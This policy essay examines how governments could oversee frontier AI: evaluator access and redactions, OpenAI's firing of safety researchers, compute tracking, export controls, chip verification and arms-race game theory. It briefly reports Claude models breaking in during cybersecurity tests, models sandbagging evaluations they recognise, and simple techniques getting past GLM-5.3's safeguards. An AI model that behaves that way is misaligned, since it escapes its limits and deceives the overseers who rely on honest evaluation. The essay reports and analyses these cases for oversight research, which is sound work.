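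METR had much better access for its next assessment, but the public saw less of the evidence. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research.

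The same work produced METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Under the terms of its access, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers can learn that important evidence exists without learning what it is. A sceptic of runaway self-improvement complained about this, and Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR agreeing that the debate urgently needs more concrete evidence.

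Redactions don't always do this much damage. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from noted exceptions, no redacted information was important to the evaluators' conclusions.

Even full access would not show regulators what a company has failed to notice. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap for eleven months, which the company had not noticed earlier. Anthropic also missed one of its own security incidents. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins by Claude models, which it then disclosed. It discovered a fourth in August while gathering transcripts for METR, according to Anthropic's *An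 alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

The fourth case is encouraging in one way, because Anthropic learned something about itself by preparing evidence for an outsider. It is also a warning, because an official who had asked Anthropic in July for its number of such incidents would have received an honest but wrong answer.

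Testing a model directly reduces reliance on the company, but models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Mehta cites research in which frontier models deliberately did worse (or "sandbagged") on evaluations they recognised. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

Regulators have faced this problem before. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less while it lasted, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Evaluators could similarly examine how AI models behave in ordinary work, especially inside the companies that build them. However, while anyone can rent a car to test it, evaluators need the developer's permission to see its internal records.

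For this reason, Mehta would discount the hours of safety testing a developer reports according to each tester's independence and access. In his illustration, an hour with a model's full weights counts as a whole hour, but an hour through the ordinary public interface counts as a fifth. If the testers were equally independent, 300 hours with the full weights would be worth more than 1,000 through the public interface. His discounts are placeholders, but a regulator who asked only for the number of hours would, in this case, reward the company whose testing was worth less.

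### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees who know where to look. When METR was brought in by OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident, its main technical contact was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at the company. METR published a detailed report in late August. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

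Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, which he describes as part of his job. He says the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes he was really fired for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three fired researchers wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that the company's handling of the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety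 researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter describes. It denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. The company agreed with the researchers that the whole industry needs to preserve the ability to monitor frontier models, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

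Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not published what its investigation found. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can have a legitimate policy against sharing information that an evaluator may need.

Whoever is right, other employees who don't know which conversation Korbak lost his job over will be careful in every conversation with METR. OpenAI could reduce this caution by writing down what staff may tell evaluators. The law currently offers limited help. California protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company with the authority to act, but that list doesn't include private evaluators such as METR.

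### Whether disclosure is an answer to ignorance

If officials know too little to write good rules, they could begin by requiring disclosure, which takes little knowledge and would help them learn more. A disclosure rule is also much easier to repeal than a disaster is to reverse, so this approach fits Collingridge's advice.

Winter and Bullock want governments to build up expertise, as well as legal powers, in advance. Recruiting experts and building secure ways to test models takes years, and a frightened government that knows little may regulate harshly and badly. Anyone who worries about clumsy regulation therefore has a reason to want well-informed officials, which is a persuasive reply to people who treat official ignorance as permanent. But Winter and Bullock go too far in suggesting that governments should prepare with little regard for the resources it takes. Few people are qualified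 to evaluate frontier models, and those a government hires are no longer available to METR or to companies' own safety teams.

The counter-argument is that compulsory reports often become a formality. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that disclosure laws for things like loans and medical treatment mostly fail, because ordinary people don't read the documents or can't use them. AI safety reports have more expert readers than mortgage forms, but developers can still reveal very little in them.

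David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned in October because he thought the company wasn't being careful enough. He argues that the underlying problem is the culture of AI companies, rather than particular rules or laws. Mowshowitz agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, and doubts that anyone can write rules that a determined company couldn't game.

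Numbers can mislead as easily as prose, and officials won't learn much from a safety score if they don't understand the test. Suppose a law required developers to publish how often their models refuse dangerous requests. A model that refused every question about suicide would score perfectly, but it would fail a person in crisis who needed to know where to find help. Anthropic gives a similar example in its advice on safety testing, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The company adds that a result can change with something as minor as the order of the answers in a multiple-choice question.

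Still, the reports so far have been informative. Mowshowitz (2026) had been sceptical of such documents but describes in *Anthropic Risk Report* learning a good deal from the August one, including that Anthropic had once let unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored. Outside review can also change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

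In both cases an expert read the report closely, and METR could compare parts of it with private evidence. A law that only requires publication doesn't guarantee a close expert reading or access to private evidence. According to Mehta, as of 2026 neither the Center for AI Standards and Innovation nor the Commerce Department's export-control bureau has the authority to make companies report AI incidents to it. He also warns that discovering a risk doesn't mean anyone will act on it, so he would assign responsibility for each kind of danger before a report arrives.

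Giving public experts access would also remove the main excuse for redaction. McCandlish worried that competitors would learn how to speed up their research. That is a reason to keep the evidence out of a public report, but not to withhold it from officials who are bound to secrecy. Those officials could read what METR read and check whether its conclusions followed.

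## Can limits on AI development be enforced?

Access to a developer's records is useful only if officials can find the developer and make it comply. Opponents of limits on AI development doubt that officials can do either. McGinnis wrote in 2010 that people could do AI research in a garage, and Koonin argues that AI development leaves no distinctive trace for inspectors to find. How far they are right depends on the activity, because training a frontier model takes far more hardware than training a small one, and copying a finished model takes almost none.

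### What a frontier developer needs

Nearly all advanced AI chips come from a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all of Nvidia's, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Three companies produce nearly all the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents of AI computing capacity, and its estimate covered only five chip designers, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.

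Developers install these chips in large data centres. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) describes a site in Memphis, Tennessee, with an estimated 1.1 million H100 equivalents, 946 megawatts of power for computing equipment and a capital cost of $35.8 billion. By November, Colossus 2 still had the most computing capacity, but Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site ranked first by power in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), with about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the average of about 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws.

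One training run doesn't need a whole site; Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2, for example. But at the costs Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate, a frontier system can no longer realistically be built in McGinnis's garage. Ball concludes that frontier development is "relatively legible to the law" because so few firms do it.

Running an AI model in a garage is easier than building one there, but it can still take a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more specialised chips for serving it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most people who download the model can't run it on their own equipment, but they can rent the hardware or wait for a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that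 models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

### What outsiders can see

Koonin is right that a data centre for training language models differs from one for weather modelling or advertising "only in degree, not in kind", but the difference can be large enough to see in satellite images. Epoch AI finds sites through these images, company announcements and permits, and often estimates their power from the visible cooling equipment. About 80 percent of the time, the estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 1,000 megawatts probably has between about 700 and 1,400.

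The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s, about 7 percent of Colossus 2's. By these figures, Horinger needs roughly 2.1 kilowatts for each H100 equivalent, while Colossus 2 needs 0.85. A country without the best chips would need a larger, more conspicuous site to do the same work.

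So Koonin is wrong that the largest projects leave no footprint, though he is right that the footprint doesn't reveal what the computers are doing. Public evidence is also far from complete. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, and sites below about 100 megawatts are harder to find. Intelligence agencies can presumably find more than a research group with public data, but nobody outside them knows how much more.

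*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) counts chips to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Of 20.2 million chips produced, researchers can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which leaves about a million unaccounted for as a rough upper limit. That limit isn't very reassuring, since a million H100s would nearly match Colossus 2. But the missing chips are probably scattered among many buyers, and *How to Catch a GPU* judges that even 100,000 H100 equivalents would be difficult, though not impossible, to conceal.

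Koonin's argument is strongest for smaller training runs, and a result that takes a large run today will take a smaller one later. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability now takes a cluster of 100,000 H100 equivalents. The table applies Ball's figure for gains in algorithmic efficiency, which implies that the computation needed for the same result falls by a factor of five each year. It assumes that every run takes the same amount of time and that each chip uses as much power as at Colossus 2.

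| Time from now | H100 equivalents needed | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 85 megawatts |
| 1 year | 20,000 | 17 megawatts |
| 2 years | 4,000 | 3.4 megawatts |
| 3 years | 800 | 0.7 megawatts |

The first cluster is already slightly smaller than those Epoch AI tries to track, although it would be very hard to hide from a government. The last cluster would use about as much power as several hundred American homes. A state might therefore be able to keep others from training a model with a given ability for a year or two, but probably not for much longer. Finding whoever is at the frontier isn't getting harder in the same way, because the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI.

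Developers can also spread a training run across several sites. The chips in a run have to share their results repeatedly, which is easiest when they are close together, but newer methods need less communication. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that the growing success of distributed training makes hidden training harder to detect. Splitting a run makes each site smaller but doesn't reduce the total number of chips. This supports the recommendation in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) to track the chips instead of relying on finding rogue data centres, which it doubts governments could do reliably.

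Koonin is right about copied weights. Even a model as large as Kimi K3 fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a government has no way to count the copies.

### How far open-weight models trail

A rule that binds only the leading companies can't keep an ability from others for long if foreign developers soon publish equally capable models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this delay on a general index of ability. For each open-weight model, it counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its developer published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

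The delay is longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, scores as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier. In the summer, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated a somewhat shorter delay of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released through most of 2025.

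These figures depend heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of roughly four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions, probably in part because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they can see. Raschka also counts from public release, and notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Three months is therefore probably near the low end of the true delay. The delay also isn't clearly shrinking. Epoch AI put the average gap in overall ability at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

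If a government stops a company from releasing a model that is very good at hacking, and a foreign developer publishes an equally good open-weight model five months later, the government has delayed public access to that ability by five months. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that progress in open-weight models has made the debate over such restrictions pointless. AISI instead sees the delay as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

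Something close to this has already happened without a law. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September, GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattacks without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulations. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

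The five months clearly had some value, so Uren goes too far. But finding a vulnerability protects users only once they install the fix. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 each. To benefit from a delay, defenders have to repair software faster than they used to.

Five months is also enough time to prepare for some dangers but not others. A software company can fix many flaws in that time, but a health service could not develop, test and stockpile a vaccine against an unknown pathogen. A temporary block on a model that could help someone make such a pathogen would end with most of the preparation unfinished. If governments expected a comparable open-weight model within months, they would need to spend the delay on measures that can be ready sooner, such as screening DNA orders.

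### The test of American export controls

American export controls are the largest attempt so far to restrict the inputs to frontier AI. In October 2022 the United States began limiting China's ability to buy advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The main aim was to keep China from using this technology to modernise its military.

Smugglers have evaded the controls on a considerable scale. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, but thought the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would exceed Horinger's capacity and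 equal about an eighth of Colossus 2's. That is enough for a serious AI project, though far less than today's largest sites have.

The US government has spent little on enforcing its export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency responsible for them, had a budget of about $191 million in 2025, or about half of 1 percent of what Colossus 2 cost to build. That budget had to cover every controlled export, from chips to aircraft parts. The enforcement record is therefore that of a poorly funded agency, and a better-funded one would surely catch more. But money wouldn't solve the whole problem, because much of the diversion takes place in third countries, where American officials can investigate only with local permission.

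Koonin points out that countries have escaped earlier export controls by routing goods through third countries and by developing their own industries. China has done both, but its own chip industry has developed slowly. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper that argues for keeping the controls, calculates that even if Huawei increased its AI chip production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's.

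The memory shortage explains part of this. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028, and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei could match Nvidia's memory by smuggling in ten times as much as it gets domestically, on top of its domestic supply. That would be extremely difficult, and Huawei would still produce only about a ninth as much computing power as Nvidia.

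The controls have evidently held back China's models much less than its chip production. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, trails the best closed models by about three months. AI Central's newsletter article *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* reports that Zhipu trained an earlier model, GLM-5, entirely on Huawei chips. Training this way is possible but expensive. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips whenever they can get them.

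Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls, so a short delay doesn't prove that the controls failed. Computing power also determines how many copies of a model a country can run, which matters for economic and military use even when rival countries' best models are equally good. Still, some people hoped that a chip shortage would keep China years behind the frontier, and it hasn't.

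The controls have also depended on the government's willingness to maintain them. On the day the Justice Department announced the smuggling case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200, a type of chip the smugglers had been moving. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce until 2028 or 2029. Smugglers would need more than 20 years to move that many chips at the rate Grunewald and Fist estimated for 2024.

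### Ways to check what chips are doing

An export licence controls who buys a chip but gives officials little idea of where it goes afterwards or what the owner does with it. Several proposals would extend supervision to the whole life of the chip.

The simplest enforcement tool is a register in which manufacturers would record each advanced chip they sold, and owners would report when they moved, resold or destroyed one. This needs no new technology. Researchers can already trace more than three-quarters of chips to an owner, so a government with legal powers could probably trace most of the rest. But inspectors would still have to visit data centres and count the chips, because false entries couldn't be detected from the register alone.

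Inspections use mostly familiar methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking suppliers' records, because a data centre contains many specialised parts besides the chips, and using cameras to make sure nobody removes or alters the hardware. Most data centres already have security cameras. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require continuous on-site checks at declared clusters. It notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance to supplement its inspections.

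Inspectors then have to determine whether the chips are training a new model, which a treaty might ban, or running a finished one, which is called inference. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that inspectors can do this with a power meter outside the chips. During most large training runs, the chips compute in step, exchange results and begin again, so their power use follows a rhythm. The paper's test detected, within a day, most of the long training runs hidden in a declared inference workload. Inspectors can check the results as often as they like without increasing the rate of false alarms.

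This is good evidence against the idea that training is undetectable, but it applies only to synchronous training, in which the chips work in step, and the inspectors must already have a meter at the site. It also doesn't directly test Koonin's example of a training run that looks like weather forecasting. One possible answer, from the draft treaty, is to restrict the numerical precision that chips can use. AI training works well with rough numbers, while weather simulations usually need more exact ones, so a chip limited to exact arithmetic would be much less useful for AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also observes that a major AI company claiming to spend $1 billion of computing power on weather simulations would look suspicious.

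On-chip mechanisms would build some of these checks into the hardware. A chip could confirm its location, record how its owner used it, or stop working unless its permission is renewed. The draft treaty would let an international council disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. These mechanisms are the least ready, because they have to withstand tampering by an owner who may have the chip for years. Nvidia also objects that a built-in kill switch would give hackers and hostile states a way to disable important systems. That risk is real, and more serious for remote shutdown than for a location check.

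*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists methods that researchers must start working on early for governments to have them later. It also warns that mechanisms that highly capable AI couldn't defeat may be very difficult to build. Governments may therefore need to rely more on simple physical measures, such as counting chips and limiting the connections between them, than on clever software.

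Until better verification methods exist, the draft treaty would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify. This would prevent unverified use, but hospitals, universities and businesses might lose computing power they were using lawfully. Governments would be more likely to accept such a rule for a few very large clusters than for every data centre.

### Which duties a government could enforce

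Which duties are feasible depends on how many people could break them and how much hardware that would take. The estimates below assume that efficiency keeps improving quickly and that frontier developers still need very large data centres.

| Duty | On whom | How long it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, audits, incident reports and secure testing | Frontier developers operating in the country | As long as frontier development needs large sites |
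| Approval before training or release | The same developers | Indefinitely for the company; usually months for the ability, unless other countries have the same rule |
| Reporting very large training runs | Data-centre operators and cloud companies | Years, if officials update the size that triggers a report |
| A worldwide ban on training models with a given ability | Every state and company with enough chips | Perhaps one or two years without much tighter control of chips |
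| Restrictions on published weights | Companies that host the models, and users | Only partly, from the day of publication |

The first duty is the easiest to enforce, and it loses little of its value when open-weight models catch up. A rule that makes a company contain the agents it is testing protects the public from that company's accidents even when a foreign developer has a similar model. The same is true of a rule that makes the company guard its weights against theft. A developer could threaten to leave, as Koonin suggests, but it can't move a 946-megawatt data centre, and most of the large sites that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States.

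Approval before release is enforceable for the same reasons. Officials can identify the company and its product, and a large business has too much to lose by openly defying them. The benefit is temporary if the rule is meant to keep an ability away from criminals, but more lasting if it is meant to make the company fix a fault in its own model. A rule that applied earlier, after training but before the company used the model internally, could give defenders more time before an open-weight rival appeared.

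Enforcement is much weaker against people who use published weights. A government can require cloud companies to refuse some customers, and it can prosecute users who commit crimes, but it can't supervise every private computer. It could stop a developer from publishing the weights, but only if it has jurisdiction over the developer.

A worldwide ban would require most of the tools described above and the agreement of the states that own the chips. Every year without a register adds millions of chips that officials will later have to locate, while algorithmic progress reduces the number a violator would need. A government that wants to keep a ban possible would therefore have to start registering chips now, before anyone knows whether a ban is necessary.

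## Would one country's restraint help its rivals?

A government that could enforce limits on its own AI companies might still refuse to impose them for fear of helping its rivals. President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He has repeatedly warned that international rules could hold the country back in its race with China, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

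The rivalry argument consists of three claims. A country that restrains its developers loses military and economic strength to countries that don't. Its restraint doesn't make the world safer, because somebody else builds the same systems anyway. The developers who continue are also more careless or hostile than those who stopped. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the concern about hostile developers when he argued that American laboratories must keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports.

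### The arms race as a game

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can make this argument precise. Katja Grace, who helped found AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, compares several simple games in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). In the first, two states decide whether to build a weapon. A state that builds loses 1 unit, and a state that builds alone also takes everything the other owns, worth 10 units. The first number in each cell is A's gain or loss, and the second is B's.

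| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, +9 |
| A builds | +9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gains 9 by building. If B builds, A loses 1 by building too, but 10 by holding back. So A should build regardless of what B does. B reasons the same way, so both build and end up with −1, when they could have had 0 by both holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would prefer that both cooperated. Koonin has this situation in mind when he predicts that countries will abandon costly agreements.

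### When the weapon may destroy its builder

The first game leaves out the danger that an AI system will escape everyone's control. Grace adds it by assuming that if either state builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe in which both states lose 10 units. The table shows the average results.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

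If B builds, A still does better by building. But if B holds back, A now loses by building, so each state wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Holding back is in each state's interest if the other also holds back, so each needs good evidence that the other is doing so.

The result depends on the probability of catastrophe, *p*. With Grace's numbers, building alone is worth 9(1 − *p*) − 11*p*, or 9 − 20*p*, which is negative only if *p* is above 45 percent. Below 45 percent, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Above 90 percent, a state would not build even if its rival did.

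The 45 percent threshold depends on numbers that Grace admits are made up, and she assumes a catastrophe is no worse than losing the race. Few experts think the danger is that high, which seems to favour racing. But if a catastrophe meant a loss of 100 units instead of 10, building alone would be worth 9 − 110*p*, and the prisoner's dilemma would end once the danger reached about 8 percent. Grace reported in 2022 that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent.

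The game assumes that two builders are no more dangerous than one, so a worse catastrophe doesn't change what A should do once B is building. That assumption is wrong if racing makes both sides cut corners. Suppose A would lose 100 units in a catastrophe, and the chance of one is 20 percent if B builds alone. If A holds back, it expects to lose 28 units, 20 from the catastrophe and 8 from the chance that B survives and takes everything. If A joins the race, it loses 1 unit and shares whatever danger results. So if the race raises the chance of catastrophe above 27 percent, A does better to hold back, even though B is building. But A's joining could also lower the danger if A is the more careful state and would finish first.

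Grace also built a model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, the rival puts everything into speed, and an AI system built without enough safety work has a 7 percent chance of causing doom. If the other side put all its effort into safety, its chance of winning would fall from 50 percent to zero, but half of its safety work would also make the rival's system safer. Full effort on safety is still the better choice in this model, because making the rival's system safer is worth more than the lost chance of winning.

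Grace claims only that her models are better than the intuition that speed is always an advantage in a race, not that they are good. The example depends heavily on the rival reading and using the safety research, which is a reason for a country to publish such research even if it keeps its other work secret.

### What a country gains by dropping safeguards

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), by Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, gives the fullest reply to the rivalry argument. Abiri describes a policy he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", which treats every month of extra speed as worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He accepts national security as the test, but argues that the policy fails that test because it rests on three false assumptions.

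The first is that a short period of faster development produces a lasting lead. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. Those figures are from 2025, but the lead is still short. Amodei puts it at 6 to 12 months, according to Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador*.

A short lead is also easy to lose, and a 90-day wait would use up half of a six-month lead. How much that matters depends on what the leader could do with the time. If rivals catch up a few months later, Abiri is right that the lead is worth little. But if a few months' lead let one country automate AI research and pull away permanently, the speed at which rivals copied earlier advances would not show that they could catch up again.

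Abiri also disputes the assumption that regulation seriously slows innovation. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD. He cites a review in which the economists Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. The review is better evidence that rules can do little harm to competitiveness than that they improve it. It is also of little use for judging a pause, which is meant to slow companies down.

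Third, he disputes the assumption that deregulation makes a country safer. He expects deregulation to help adversaries with cyberattacks and propaganda in the near term, and with biological weapons in the medium term. In the long term, he expects it to lead countries to deploy systems they can't control. Each country's attempt to get ahead would make all of them more vulnerable.

Abiri's reply works best for rules that protect a country from its own companies' mistakes, such as duties to guard a model's weights and contain agents during tests. A government has good reason to impose these even in a prisoner's dilemma. His reply is weaker for limits on what a model will help its users do. If capabilities spread as fast as he says, those limits would help for only a few months unless China had similar ones.

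### A rival that sees less danger

The assurance game leads to restraint only if both states think the danger is high. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 units, and state A puts its probability at 20 percent and state B at 5 percent. By B's estimate, building alone is worth 3.5 units, so B will build whatever A does. A would prefer mutual restraint, but if its joining B wouldn't add to the danger, A expects to lose 28 units by holding back and 21 by building, so it will build too.

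Chinese responses to American calls for a slowdown suggest that helping rivals is a real problem. Eric Xu of Huawei said that Chinese laboratories couldn't yet see the risks American ones reported and should build faster (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). A Russian technology site reported that China's foreign ministry saw no reason for a pause (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития ИИ*). Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (Free Press Journal, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*).

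Xu's reason may not hold for long. If Chinese developers are less than a year behind, they should soon have models capable of the kind of break-in that alarmed American companies. Detailed reports of American incidents could help them recognise the danger sooner, so sharing evidence could encourage restraint more effectively than asking for promises.

Gao's position is also narrower than the slogan. He would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which are among those that most worry Amodei and Sanders. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wants the law to require companies to report incidents. But a call to slow down is less credible when it comes from whoever is ahead, and Gong also said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests.

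American companies took some precautions without waiting for China. OpenAI temporarily stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September, according to Xataka, and asked about a quarter of its product engineers to concentrate on safety. Altman said slowing down put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. Such precautions are easier for companies that lead by several months than for companies level with their rivals.

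### When countries have held back

Grace argues that people treat technology as more inevitable than it is. Governments and scientists have slowed work on geoengineering, gene drives and the genetic modification of people, all of which might be valuable. Even without deliberate restraint, useful work can wait for years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. The comparison with AI is limited, though, because few people recognised penicillin's value, whereas companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI.

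Five attempts at restraint are more useful comparisons, because people knew what they were giving up.

| Technology | Main steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, in force from 1970 | Nine states have them; in 1963 President Kennedy feared 15 to 25 might by the 1970s |
| Biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention, opened in 1972, in force from 1975 | The Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale |
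| Chemicals that destroy ozone | Montreal Protocol, agreed in 1987, in force from 1989 | Countries have phased out about 99 percent of them, and the ozone layer is recovering |
| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) | Scientists' moratorium in 1974, Asilomar conference in 1975, US guidelines in 1976 | Research resumed under safety rules, which regulators later relaxed |
| Human reproductive cloning | National bans, mostly since 1997; non-binding UN declaration in 2005 | No confirmed birth of a cloned person |

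The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered states without nuclear weapons help with civil nuclear power in return for not acquiring them, and many of these states also had an ally's promise of protection. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Because the treaty let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, it is a better precedent for keeping a technology from spreading than for persuading the countries that already have it to give it up.

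The Biological Weapons Convention is the strongest historical support for the rivalry argument. The United States had renounced these weapons in 1969, the decision Joy took as his precedent. The convention included no inspections, and within about a year of signing it the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian institutes that worked on weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted to the weapons programme only in 1992.

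American restraint didn't lead the Soviet Union to stop, but it didn't leave the United States defenceless either, because nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. The United States had given up a weapon it hardly needed, and the same isn't true of advanced AI.

The Montreal Protocol was much easier to keep. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and countries agreed on the treaty two years later. Legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) describes an American government estimate that cutting ozone-depleting chemicals would cost the country $21 billion and bring Americans more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, even if no other country joined. The United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma, because it stood to gain even by acting alone.

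Other countries also had reasons to join. The treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. Cheating left traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned chemical. They later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

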